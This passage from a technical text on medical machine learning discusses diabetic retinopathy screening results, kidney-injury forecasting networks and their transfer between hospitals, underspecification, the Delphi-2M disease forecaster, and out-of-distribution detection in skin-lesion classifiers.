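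The system did well on accuracy. Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites. Retina specialists also read every image as a safeguard. For sight-threatening disease, the network had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the specialists.

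The programme referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), including people with ungradable images or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease. Referring everyone with an ungradable image protects them only if they attend the follow-up appointment. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, said the study left open whether on-the-spot results have their supposed benefits, including better attendance after referral.

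### Seven algorithms on the same patients

Good results for two systems do not show that others work as well. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven algorithms from five companies on 311,604 images of 23,724 American veterans, regardless of image quality. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, according to HealthDay News (2021). Depending on the algorithm, 6% to 17% of patients with a negative result had disease that needed referral. Most of the algorithms did no better than the human graders.

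Poor photographs, many of which a clinic would have retaken, may explain some of the low figures. They are a weaker explanation for the gap between 51% and 86%, because all seven algorithms received the same images.

Duggal (2025) found even wider variation among three algorithms in an Indian public-health setting. Sensitivity ranged from 60% to 80% and specificity from 14% to 96%.

The choice of grading scale also affects measured sensitivity. In a Dutch study described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% when specialists graded the patients' images on one scale and 68% when they used another. The patients and the software were the same, but the two scales set different thresholds for referral.

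### Screening on a large scale

Google's system has screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, evaluated it on one photograph from each of 4,537 patients, sampled at random from 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The system graded four patients with severe or proliferative disease as moderate, but it also refers moderate cases, so it referred everyone in the sample with severe or proliferative disease. About half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years. When the researchers included macular oedema, the system failed to refer 3.7% of patients with sight-threatening disease.

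The 97.0% covers gradable photographs only. The network rejected 947 of the 4,537 photographs (20.9%) as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the human graders. That was more than the 674 it graded as moderate or worse retinopathy. The researchers had set a strict threshold for gradability to protect accuracy, and they noted that a hospital could choose a looser one. They also kept only photographs on which three graders agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases and made the results look better.

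The network refused 32.5% of patients over 60 and 14.9% of the rest. Brant and colleagues suspected that cloudy lenses and pupils that did not open fully were the cause. If refused patients never saw a specialist, a network with 97% sensitivity would find about 65% of the disease in the older group and 83% in the younger one, assuming disease was equally common in refused patients. The Indian programme referred them, so the immediate burden was extra travel for patients and extra examinations for specialists.

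In Spain, the NaIA-RD tool helped general practitioners screen more than 42,000 patients. The same review that describes the Dutch study reports that the tool raised the doctors' sensitivity while specificity stayed high. Used alone, it would have cut the number of cases they had to read to less than a quarter without missing any sight-threatening disease. However, the count of missed disease covers only patients whom a general practitioner had referred, so it leaves out any cases that both the doctor and the tool missed.

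Use in the United States has grown slowly. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* listed three systems with FDA clearance in 2026: EyeArt, Aeye-DS and LumineticsCore, the new name for IDx-DR. Brant and colleagues cite only 3,440 billed AI eye screenings between 2019 and 2023 in a database of 107 million patients. The manufacturer of IDx-DR claims that more than 1,000 clinics use it. *AI From hype to real world clinical value* (2026) attributes slow adoption to payment and the practical work of fitting the systems into clinics.

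It is also unclear how much sight the systems have saved. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* points out that most studies measure diagnostic accuracy rather than what happens to patients.

### Why the results have carried over to new populations

Google's system gave similar results in several countries. For moderate or worse retinopathy, Brant and colleagues list a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96% in an earlier Thai study, and a sensitivity of 89–93% and a specificity of 92–98% in two groups of Indian patients. These results varied much less than those of the pneumonia and COVID-19 networks that other researchers tested at new hospitals.

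One likely reason is that the evidence for the diagnosis is in the photograph. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that although retinopathy is more common in some ethnic groups, bleeds and microaneurysms mean the same thing in all of them. Several eye doctors can grade the same picture, so developers don't have to take labels from hospital reports, as Zech and colleagues did, or from deaths that depended on treatment, as in the Pittsburgh data. The trials of IDx-DR and of Google's system in Thailand also excluded people who had already had laser treatment of the retina. Laser scars could otherwise have become a shortcut, as chest drains did.

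The photographs are also fairly uniform, since most programmes use a 45-degree view of the same part of the retina. Gulshan and colleagues used photographs from hundreds of clinics and several makes of camera, partly to prevent the network from relying on quirks of one machine. The gate then removes many of the worst images. Referral at the moderate stage adds a margin for error, because a network can grade severe disease one stage too low and still refer the patient.

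A comparison within eye medicine supports part of this explanation. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) produces cross-sectional scans of the retina, which networks can use to sort patients with many different eye diseases. *AI From hype to real world clinical value* calls this work highly promising but more dependent on the site. Both the broader task and the differences between scanners may contribute, and it is hard to tell which matters more. A well-defined disease and a standard photograph are not enough by themselves, since all seven algorithms in the veterans' study had both and several still did badly.

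Young people's retinas often have a bright sheen. *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) warns that this sheen can be mistaken for exudates. Abràmoff and colleagues suspected this was why IDx-DR gave more false alarms in people under 65.

They found no significant difference in accuracy by race among the patients whose results they could analyse. Black participants made up 28% of that group and 47% of the 73 people left out. This gap does not prove that the gate works less well for Black patients, because the gate excluded only 33 of the 73, and the other 40 lacked a complete reference reading. But it is a good reason to report refusals, as well as accuracy, by group.

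### Eye diseases the networks do not report

These systems grade only one disease and its complications. A person with glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, can get a correct negative result for retinopathy while the glaucoma goes undetected. The image-quality check doesn't flag the case when the photograph is sharp.

In the IDx-DR trial, the reference readers noted an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 people. The device did not flag six of them, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimated that about two of the six had some form of glaucoma. Another 26 people had deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. The device did not flag 13 of them and flagged the other 13 only for diabetic retinopathy, so a positive result did not mean that it had detected signs of macular degeneration.

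Abràmoff and colleagues defended screening for diabetic retinopathy alone because early detection has proven benefits for that disease but not yet for glaucoma or macular degeneration. This is reasonable for patients who would otherwise have no eye examination, and fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have theirs on schedule. The defence is weaker if a patient skips a full examination because of a negative result, since a full examination includes tests, such as eye pressure measurement, that no photograph can replace. Gulshan and colleagues also warned that their own system does not replace a full examination.

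Flat photographs can miss some of the disease that IDx-DR is meant to detect. OCT showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people in the trial, but expert readers identified only six of them from photographs. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19, perhaps because most also had visible retinopathy.

Newer products screen for more diseases. Ophthalmology Times' *Offline smartphone AI accurately detects DR, glaucoma and AMD in real-world study* describes Medios-AI, an Indian system that checks one photograph for diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration without an internet connection. Medios-AI might catch the patients whom IDx-DR missed, but a person with a fourth disease could still test negative for all three.

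## Forecasting kidney injury and later disease from health records

Eye-screening networks are used to detect damage already visible in a photograph, but hospitals also want networks for prognosis. In 2019, in one of the best-known examples, researchers at Google-owned DeepMind used a network to forecast acute kidney injury in hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead.

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors recognise it by a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Stage 1 begins when creatinine rises by 0.3 milligrams per decilitre or reaches 1.5 times the patient's usual level. Stage 2 begins at about double the usual level and stage 3 at about triple. The worst cases need dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood. By the time creatinine rises, the damage is often hard to reverse, and alerts sent at that point do not seem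 to change patients' outcomes. An earlier warning might give doctors time to act.

### A new forecast every six hours

The DeepMind network learned from the records of 703,782 adults treated by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), 94% of them men. According to Scientific American, the records contained more than 600,000 different health indicators.

The network was recurrent, which means that it processes a record in time order and carries a summary forward from one step to the next. Each step covered six hours. In the simplest kind of recurrent network, the calculation at step *t* is

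$$h_t = g(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1} + b), \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v\cdot h_t + c)}}$$

where x_t holds the new entries in the record, h_t is the list of hidden units and *g* is the non-linear step. The weights in *U* let a blood test from Monday affect the risk on Wednesday. The probability p_t is the forecast for the next 48 hours, and the program updates it after every step.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?*, a review of such models, reports that the network's AUC was 0.934 for predicting kidney injury within 24 hours, 0.921 within 48 hours and 0.914 within 72 hours. With the alert threshold set to give two false alerts for every true one, the network predicted 55.8% of all episodes and 90.2% of those that later required dialysis.

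A model with an AUC of 0.92 can give so many false alerts because new kidney injury is rare at any given moment. Cao (2024), in *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*, found that in veterans who did not yet have kidney injury, about 3.5% of six-hour checks, or 35 in 1,000, were followed by it within 48 hours. A network that correctly flagged 20 of those 35 with a specificity of 96% would still give 39 false alerts.

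About half of the DeepMind network's false alerts came during hospital stays in which the patient did have kidney injury, but the alert came more than 48 hours before the injury or after it had begun. Doctors might still find the early alerts useful, but the late ones did not predict the injury.

### Rebuilding the model and testing it on women

The DeepMind network predicted 56.0% of the episodes in men and 44.8% of those in women. The overall figure of 55.8% barely reflects the lower rate in women, because women had so few of the episodes.

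DeepMind did not release the network, so Cao and other researchers at the University of Michigan rebuilt part of the work. Because the VA's computers lacked the graphics processors needed to train large neural networks efficiently, the team copied DeepMind's decision-tree version, in which each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The results come from this reconstruction, so they are indirect evidence about the network, which had learned from the same kind of records. Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women* presented them as a test of Google's deep-learning system.

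The rebuilt model used data on 278,813 veterans from 118 hospitals. It had an AUC of 0.820 for any kidney injury, compared with 0.889 for DeepMind's own tree model. It used 1,467 inputs instead of 3,599, and none were billing codes. Its AUC at individual VA hospitals ranged from 0.615 to 0.985, though small numbers of cases probably explain some of the spread.

Cao then tested the model on 165,359 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, where half the patients were women. It predicted kidney injury of any stage slightly better there than at the VA, with an AUC of 0.847, and did about equally well for men and women. For injury of stage 2 or worse, the AUC fell from 0.774 at the VA to 0.655 in Michigan. The gap between men and women was clearest for stage 3 or worse.

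| AUC for stage 3 or worse | VA men | VA women | Michigan men | Michigan women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 160 steps of training | 0.839 | 0.711 | 0.827 | 0.763 |
| After ten more steps on Michigan data | 0.828 | 0.691 | 0.886 | 0.855 |

The ten extra steps, each adding another round of trees, fixed most of the problem in Michigan. The gap between the sexes shrank from six points to three, and the AUC for stage 2 or worse rose to 0.818. Among veterans, the gap grew by one point. Cao describes this as worsening, but the change is far smaller than the uncertainty in the women's figures.

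The published margin of error for women at the VA, 0.65 to 0.77, is too narrow because the calculation treats every six-hour check as a separate case. Only 94 women in the VA data set reached stage 3, and the test set contained a random fifth of the patients. The AUC of 0.711 therefore probably depends on about 19 women who reached stage 3, each counted several times.

If the only problem had been too few women in the training data, the extra training should have helped women everywhere. Cao also checked whether the women at the VA were a different kind of patient. The team selected Michigan women who resembled the female veterans in age, race, kidney disease and heart failure, and the updated model still did well on them. Cao concluded that the VA probably treats or tests women differently from men in ways that affect the forecast. That is plausible, but nobody measured the VA's practices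 directly, the matching covered only those four characteristics, and the extra training had fitted the model to Michigan's own care practices.

In the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, Cao recommended this kind of updating for hospitals that lack the resources to build their own model. The results support this recommendation for Michigan, but the same ten steps did not improve the model for female veterans, so a hospital should check the updated model on its own patients.

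Other studies have not found the same gap. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* trained models on intensive-care patients of one sex, tested them on the other, and found no problem after correcting for how common kidney injury was in each group. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* reports an AUC of about 0.82 to 0.84 for both sexes. Intensive-care staff monitor all their patients closely, which may reduce differences in testing.

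A model trained on either sex can be less accurate for the other. In *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma*, a network trained on men's records to forecast liver cancer had an AUC of 0.927 in men and 0.834 in women. A version trained on women's records had an AUC of 0.838 in women and 0.773 in men. Training on both sexes gave better results than training on either one.

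### The same network at five hospitals

In *Federated machine learning for predicting acute kidney injury in critically ill patients*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on intensive-care patients at Taichung Veterans General Hospital in Taiwan and tested it at new hospitals. The network used 21 measurements to forecast kidney injury 24 hours ahead. It had an AUC of 0.911 on later patients at the Taichung hospital.

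| Hospital | Patients | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taichung Veterans (training hospital) | 2,871 | 0.911 | 76% | 74% |
| Mackay Memorial | 12,483 | 0.865 | 76% | 58% |
| National Cheng Kung | 10,768 | 0.825 | 66% | 72% |
| Kaohsiung Medical | 12,299 | 0.812 | 67% | 56% |
| Taipei Veterans | 2,874 | 0.760 | 55% | 86% |

The network ranked patients least accurately at Taipei Veterans, yet most of its alerts there were correct. Because 67% of the patients had kidney injury, even a poorly targeted alert was likely to be right.

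Huang and colleagues suggested that the high rate of kidney injury at Taipei Veterans, along with a different mix of patients, explained the drop in AUC. The rate by itself cannot lower the AUC. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, use the term prior probability shift for a change in how common the outcome is. By itself, such a change spoils only the calibration. The training hospital had a rate of 31%, so the correct odds at a hospital with a rate of 67% are

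$$\frac{0.67/0.33}{0.31/0.69} \approx 4.5$$

times as high, and a forecast of 30% should be about 66%. The fall in AUC must come from something else, such as patients whose early signs were harder to tell apart, or differences in how staff recorded them.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, found similar losses across six American health systems and traced them to differences in which risk factors mattered.

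Huang's team tried to repair the network with federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and sends only the weights, not patient records, to a central server, which combines them and returns the result for another round. After 30 rounds, the AUC at the four outside hospitals was 0.012 to 0.039 higher than the original network's, but this recovered only part of the loss. A systematic review, *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, concludes that using few inputs and adjusting the model locally matter more than a complex design when moving a model between hospitals.

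Even the figure of 0.911 may overstate the network's performance in practice. For patients who developed kidney injury, the researchers took measurements starting exactly 24 hours before it began. On a ward, nobody knows in advance when the injury will begin, and the network has to make forecasts all day. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* reports tests of three networks on 157,323 admissions, first at a single moment and then every 12 hours, as a hospital would use them. The network with the highest AUC at a single moment, 0.961, was the worst in continuous use. Doctors using it would have had to check between 18 and 564 patients to find one real case, compared with about two for a network with an AUC of 0.924.

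### Training runs that agree on the test and disagree elsewhere

Testing a trained network at another hospital shows only how that network behaves there. A second network from the same program, trained on the same patients, can behave differently there even if both scored the same at the first hospital. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, named this problem underspecification, because the training data and the usual test do not specify which of many equally accurate networks the program will produce.

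A small invented example shows how it happens. Let *x* be 1 if a patient's creatinine has started to creep up, and 0 otherwise. Let *n* be 1 if staff took blood during the night. At the training hospital, staff take blood at night only from patients whose creatinine is creeping up, so *x* and *n* are always equal. The model's score is

$$s = -3 + ax + bn$$

Only the sum of *a* and *b* affects the error on these patients. Suppose the error is lowest when the sum is 4. Because *x* and *n* are equal for every patient, back-propagation changes *a* and *b* by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. A run that starts with *a* larger by 1 ends with *a* at 2.5 and *b* at 1.5, while a run that starts with *b* larger by 1 ends with these values swapped.

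| Patient | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable creatinine, no night test | 5% | 5% |
| Rising creatinine, night test | 73% | 73% |
| Stable creatinine, night test | 18% | 38% |
| Rising creatinine, no night test | 38% | 18% |

The training hospital has only the kinds of patient in the first two rows, so no test there can distinguish the two runs. At a hospital that takes blood from everyone at night, the first run predicts a risk of 18% for a patient with stable creatinine, and the second predicts 38%. If the alert threshold is 30%, the second run raises an alert for every stable patient and the first for none.

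D'Amour and colleagues found this behaviour in medical networks of realistic size. They trained sets of retinopathy networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The networks were similarly accurate on photographs from familiar cameras, but their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Networks for skin conditions had similar overall accuracy but differed on particular skin types. The researchers also trained kidney-injury networks on the veterans' records, then altered the timing and selection of blood tests in test patients' records. Networks that had been about equally accurate responded differently to the change, and some patients would have got an alert from one network but not from another.

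Choosing the copy with the best score on held-out patients doesn't solve this, because their records contain the same coincidences as the training records. A developer has to decide which changes the network should withstand and test those directly, for example by moving the blood tests to another time of day. Running several copies and checking where they disagree also helps, unless every copy relies on the night test.

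Underspecification connects the two problems that neural networks raise in medicine, opaque reasoning and unreliable predictions outside the training data. Unlike the Pittsburgh network's interchangeable lists of weights, these runs describe different functions, but their predictions differ only for patients on whom the developers have not tested them. A reader could tell from the weights which run relied more on the night test if there were only two inputs, but in a network with thousands of inputs and several layers, neither the weights nor the usual accuracy score shows this.

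Post-hoc explanations do not reliably fill the gap. Huang and colleagues used Shapley values, which divide the difference between a patient's forecast and the average forecast among the inputs. Urine output, diuretics, pulse and creatinine ranked highest, and the researchers wrote that this mitigates the black-box problem. But Shapley values can be calculated in different ways. One method varies each input separately and would give the night test more credit in run 2 than in run 1, but it requires testing the model on combinations that no real patient had. Another method considers only combinations that occur in the data. Since *x* and *n* always occur together there, it splits the credit equally between them in both runs and hides the difference between the runs.

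An accurate list of influential inputs also does not show why they are influential. Doctors often give diuretics, which increase urine output, to patients who have too much fluid in the body. Diuretics may rank high because doctors prescribe them to patients they judge to be getting worse.

### Forecasting a thousand diseases

The kidney networks forecast one event a day or two ahead. Delphi-2M, which Artem Shmatko and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, forecasts more than 1,000 diseases over many years. It uses a person's past diagnoses, their age at each diagnosis, and their sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking.

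The design comes from language models, with diagnoses in place of text. Delphi-2M takes the diagnoses so far and gives a yearly rate, λ, for each possible next one, including death. If the rates stay constant until something happens, then

$$P(\text{nothing new in } t \text{ years}) = e^{-t\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad P(\text{next event is } k) = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

If a man's only risks were diabetes at 0.03 a year, stroke at 0.01 and death at 0.01 (invented figures), he would have a 95% chance of getting through a year with none of them, and diabetes would have a 60% chance of coming first. To look further ahead, the program picks the next event at random according to these probabilities, adds it to his history, recalculates the rates and repeats. Thousands of simulated futures give an estimate of his health up to 20 years ahead. An error in an early rate carries forward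 because each simulated diagnosis becomes an input for the next step.

Shmatko and colleagues trained the model on about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a long-term study of half a million British volunteers. They compared people of the same sex and similar age, so that ranking older people above younger ones would not raise the model's score. The average AUC across diseases was about 0.76, and it fell to about 0.70 for forecasts ten years ahead. They then ran the model, with its weights unchanged, on the records of 1.9 million people in Denmark, where the average was about 0.67. That is a modest drop for a move to another country's health system, but the UK average was already well below that of the kidney networks.

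Accuracy falls faster for some events than for others as the forecast period lengthens. *Predicting in-hospital outcomes of patients with acute kidney injury* describes a Chinese network, based on data from 137,084 patients, that forecasts outcomes for people who already have kidney injury. Its AUC for death fell from 0.951 over 24 hours to 0.931 over seven days, while its AUC for dialysis fell from 0.883 to 0.780. One possible reason is that dialysis depends partly on a doctor's decision, which events later in the week may affect.

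A second difficulty for Delphi-2M is that it was trained on volunteers from UK Biobank. They tend to be healthier and better off than the British population, and few belong to ethnic minorities. They also had to survive until they joined, at ages from 40 to 69. Suppose half the people who get a certain disease at 20 die of it before they are 40. UK Biobank can include only the other half, so a model trained on it will learn that the disease is much less dangerous than it is. The Danish registers cover almost everyone in the country, so testing on them is more informative than testing on another sample of volunteers. But a test can only measure the effect of such a bias, which remains in the model's weights.

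The researchers also found that the model had learned where diagnoses came from. Some participants had detailed hospital records, while others had mostly reports from a family doctor or from themselves. A diagnosis that usually comes from hospital records can therefore raise the forecast for other such diagnoses, partly because it shows that the person's hospital records are in the data. Models that rely on the hospital marker on a chest X-ray use the same kind of shortcut.

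### Records that change over time

A network with fixed weights goes out of date as hospitals change. Wan and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, a change in the inputs, from concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Changes in billing codes can cause either.

The DeepMind network used diagnosis codes from the ninth edition of an international list. Cao points out that American hospitals had moved to the tenth edition by the time the network's developers published their results. If someone fed the network new records without translating the codes, its input would be missing the old code for kidney cancer even for patients who had the disease. The training data would not determine what weight to give the new code, but a simple check for unknown codes would catch the problem.

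Concept shift is harder to notice. The code for kidney cancer was one of the most influential inputs, possibly because it signals that a surgeon is about to remove a kidney. If surgeons began removing only the tumour in more of these patients, the code would appear as often as before but would indicate a lower risk.

A hospital can check a 48-hour forecast within two days but must wait ten years to check a ten-year forecast. Researchers can test a ten-year model today only by withholding the last ten years of records from it, which shows how well it would have worked for patients in 2016. Some patients will have moved away or died of something else during those ten years, so their records don't show whether they would have developed the forecast disease. A new drug introduced in that time may also have made the forecast obsolete.

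### Forecasts that change what happens

Even a prompt check of the forecasts becomes misleading once doctors act on them. In another invented example, the network flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and those 100 have a 40% risk of kidney injury under ordinary care. The other 900 have a 3% risk. Doctors respond to each alert by stopping drugs that harm the kidneys, which prevents half of the injuries in the flagged group.

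| | Doctors do not see the alerts | Doctors act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Injuries among the 900 others | 27 | 27 |
| Share of alerts followed by injury | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |

The network has prevented 20 injuries, but every measure of its accuracy has worsened, so a hospital that tracked only those measures might switch it off.

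Retraining on the new records could do more harm. The updated network would learn that such patients have a 20% risk. If the hospital alerts doctors at 30%, the alerts would stop, doctors would go back to ordinary care, and the risk would return to 40%. The Pittsburgh records probably had the same flaw for asthma patients.

A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a network estimates that an intensive-care patient has a 70% risk of death, and the doctors and family decide to stop treatment because of that estimate. The patient dies, and the death counts as a correct forecast. If this happens often, the network will look more accurate than it is, and nobody can tell from the records which patients would have survived with treatment.

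A hospital can separate the forecast from its effects by withholding alerts for some flagged patients at random and comparing them with the flagged patients whose alerts were sent. In the example above, with 100 patients in each group, it would expect 40 injuries without alerts and 20 with them, and chance would typically shift the difference by about six. Withholding a warning is easier to defend while nobody knows whether acting on it helps, which is still the case for kidney injury. According to *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, an earlier review of models tested at outside hospitals found only limited evidence that they benefit patients.

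## Skin-lesion networks and diseases they were not trained on

A network that diagnoses skin lesions usually chooses from a fixed list of diagnoses, and some patients have a disease that is not on it. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) tested for this in its 2019 public competition. The 25,331 training images covered eight diagnoses, including melanoma, ordinary moles and basal cell carcinoma. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, 2,047 of the 8,238 test images belonged to a ninth category, "unknown", which never appeared in training. A network with only eight possible answers gets all of those images wrong, so it can classify at most about 75% of the test images correctly.

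*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review, reports that the competition's best algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on familiar kinds of image and 58.8% on a set closer to clinical practice. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis. Diagnoses absent from training were particularly hard. Some later work leaves the unknown images out of the test. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, for example, describes a system built for the eight diagnoses and tested only on them. This test fairly measures how well the system separates the eight, but a clinic cannot remove patients with other diagnoses in advance.

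The probabilities can hide how badly a lesion fits the list, because the softmax function uses only the differences between the scores. Here is an invented network with three possible diagnoses:

| Lesion | Melanoma score | Mole score | Keratosis score | Probability of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 13 | 10 | 10 | 91% |
| Fungal infection | −7 | −10 | −10 | 91% |

The infection's scores are all far lower, which may mean the network found few signs of any of the three diseases, but the probability is the same. The raw scores are not a dependable guide either, because the training error depends only on the probabilities and so does not directly fix the overall level of the scores.

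### Skin tone and uncommon diseases

In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues tested dermatology networks on 656 images they had collected, which showed diverse skin tones and many uncommon diseases. Pathology had confirmed every diagnosis. An early version of the study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), reported that the networks' AUCs were 29% to 40% below their original results, so a network that had scored 0.90 would fall to between 0.54 and 0.64. Training methods meant to make networks more robust did not correct the drop without more diverse training images.

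Further training on the new images closed the gap in the networks' performance between light and dark skin. Daneshjou and colleagues also found that dermatologists did worse on dark skin and uncommon diseases. Dermatologists often label the images that networks learn from, so their mistakes can become part of the training data. Some of the networks' drop in performance may also come from how the images were selected. Doctors mainly biopsy lesions that worry them, so the harmless lesions in a set like this probably look more suspicious than most.

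Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the effect of skin tone from that of unfamiliar diseases. They trained a network on images of cancers and similar growths, froze its weights, and fitted a small logistic regression to its internal features for each new task. Balanced accuracy was 0.62 on the eight categories the network had learned, but 0.21 on seven broad categories in a collection of mostly other conditions, such as eczema and infections. Guessing among those seven categories would score 0.14.

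The network's features barely separated the unfamiliar conditions. Missing labels cannot explain the drop, because the small regression was trained on the right ones. DINOv3, the general image model, did better than the network on these conditions (0.31) but worse on the cancer images (0.47). Kunwor and colleagues think that training on cancer images made the network discard details that help distinguish eczema from a fungal infection but not a melanoma from a mole.

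To test the effect of skin tone, they used Daneshjou's images and found a gap of 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst of three skin-tone groups. The cancer network did worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 on the darkest. They concluded that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone. The large drop on unfamiliar diseases supports the claim that disease matters, but the study provides little evidence about skin tone, because each group had only 55 to 77 test images. In groups that small, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.1 between the best and the worst. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a systematic review, pooled earlier studies and found an AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin.

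### A test with 65 unseen conditions

More diverse training data helps networks handle different skin tones, but no collection will contain every rare disease. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021), a Google study, tested whether a network could flag diseases absent from its training data. The study used 14,427 cases, each with up to six photographs, from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Twenty-six conditions had at least 100 cases each. The other 199 were individually rare, but together such conditions made up about a fifth of all cases in the larger collection the study drew on.

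The test contained 1,192 cases of the 26 common conditions and 937 cases of 65 rare conditions that were absent from training. The detection AUC below measures how well each method ranks unfamiliar cases above familiar ones. The last column gives the share of familiar cases that the network diagnosed correctly.

| Method | Detection AUC | Familiar cases diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training cases | 0.681 | 69.1% |
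| Highest class probability | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| One extra class for rare conditions | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| 68 extra classes | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| 68 extra classes, with an added penalty | 0.794 | 74.0% |
| Five such networks averaged | 0.816 | 75.6% |
| Five networks with different early training | 0.830 | 76.3% |

### The highest class probability

The simplest detector flags a case if the network's highest probability is below a threshold, such as 60%. This adds almost no computation, because the network already produces the probabilities. However, a typical mole that looks a little like a melanoma may get 55% for mole and 45% for melanoma, so the detector flags it although both are on the network's list. An unlisted disease that strongly resembles a listed one gets a high probability and is not flagged. The detector also misses inputs with extreme values, because a ReLU network's confidence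 tends to rise far from its training data.

### Distance from the training cases

Another detector ignores the answer and looks at the features, *h*, that the network computes just before it. Roy and colleagues' network had 512 of them. The program records the average features, μ_c, of the training cases with each diagnosis *c*, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new case is its distance from the nearest average, in units of that variation:

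$$D(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-\mu_c)}$$

Suppose there were only two features, unrelated to each other. One reflects colour and has a standard deviation of 4 among the training cases, and the other reflects border sharpness and has a standard deviation of 1. A lesion 4 units from the nearest average in colour alone has a distance of 1, while one 4 units away in sharpness alone has a distance of 4. With a threshold of 3, the program flags only the second lesion, which is sensible if colour varies a lot among ordinary lesions.

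In Roy and colleagues' test this method did worse than the highest class probability, which they blamed on a lack of data. A covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 separate entries, and some of the 26 conditions had only about 80 training cases. But if training on cancer has erased the difference between eczema and a fungal infection from the features, no distance calculated from those features can reveal it, even with more data of the same kind.

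The discount for features that vary a lot can also make a detector miss unfamiliar images. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 25,266 ISIC images without pen marks, rulers or colour charts, then tested 40 detectors on images that had ink or charts in them. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, although black ink looks less like a lesion and would be expected to stand out more. The paper is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

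The researchers recoloured the charts to check whether other differences between the images explained the poorer detection of dark charts. Most detectors still did worse on colours unlike a lesion's. The researchers also added small squares to chest X-rays and trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, but dark squares became easier to detect when the hearts in the training films were darkened. The researchers propose that colour and brightness already vary a lot in the features, so methods like the Mahalanobis distance discount even a large change. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several methods, which supports this explanation.

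Methods based on earlier features lost 7.1 points of AUC on average when the ink or chart was unlike a lesion in colour, compared with 1.5 points for those based on the network's output or last hidden layer. But on charts in such colours, the best method based on earlier features still scored 0.96, while the best of the others scored 0.77. On ink in such colours, none of the 40 detectors scored above 0.75, even with its best settings. Missing the ink would matter in a clinic because the network's accuracy was about 20 points lower on images with purple ink and 9 points lower on those with black ink.

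### Disagreement among several networks

An ensemble treats disagreement between separately trained networks, like the two training runs in the kidney example, as a warning. Let *H* be the entropy of a set of probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The disagreement among *T* networks is

$$U = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where p̄ is their average prediction. With two networks and two diagnoses:

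| Network 1, melanoma | Network 2, melanoma | Average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 99% | 1% | 50% | 0.92 |
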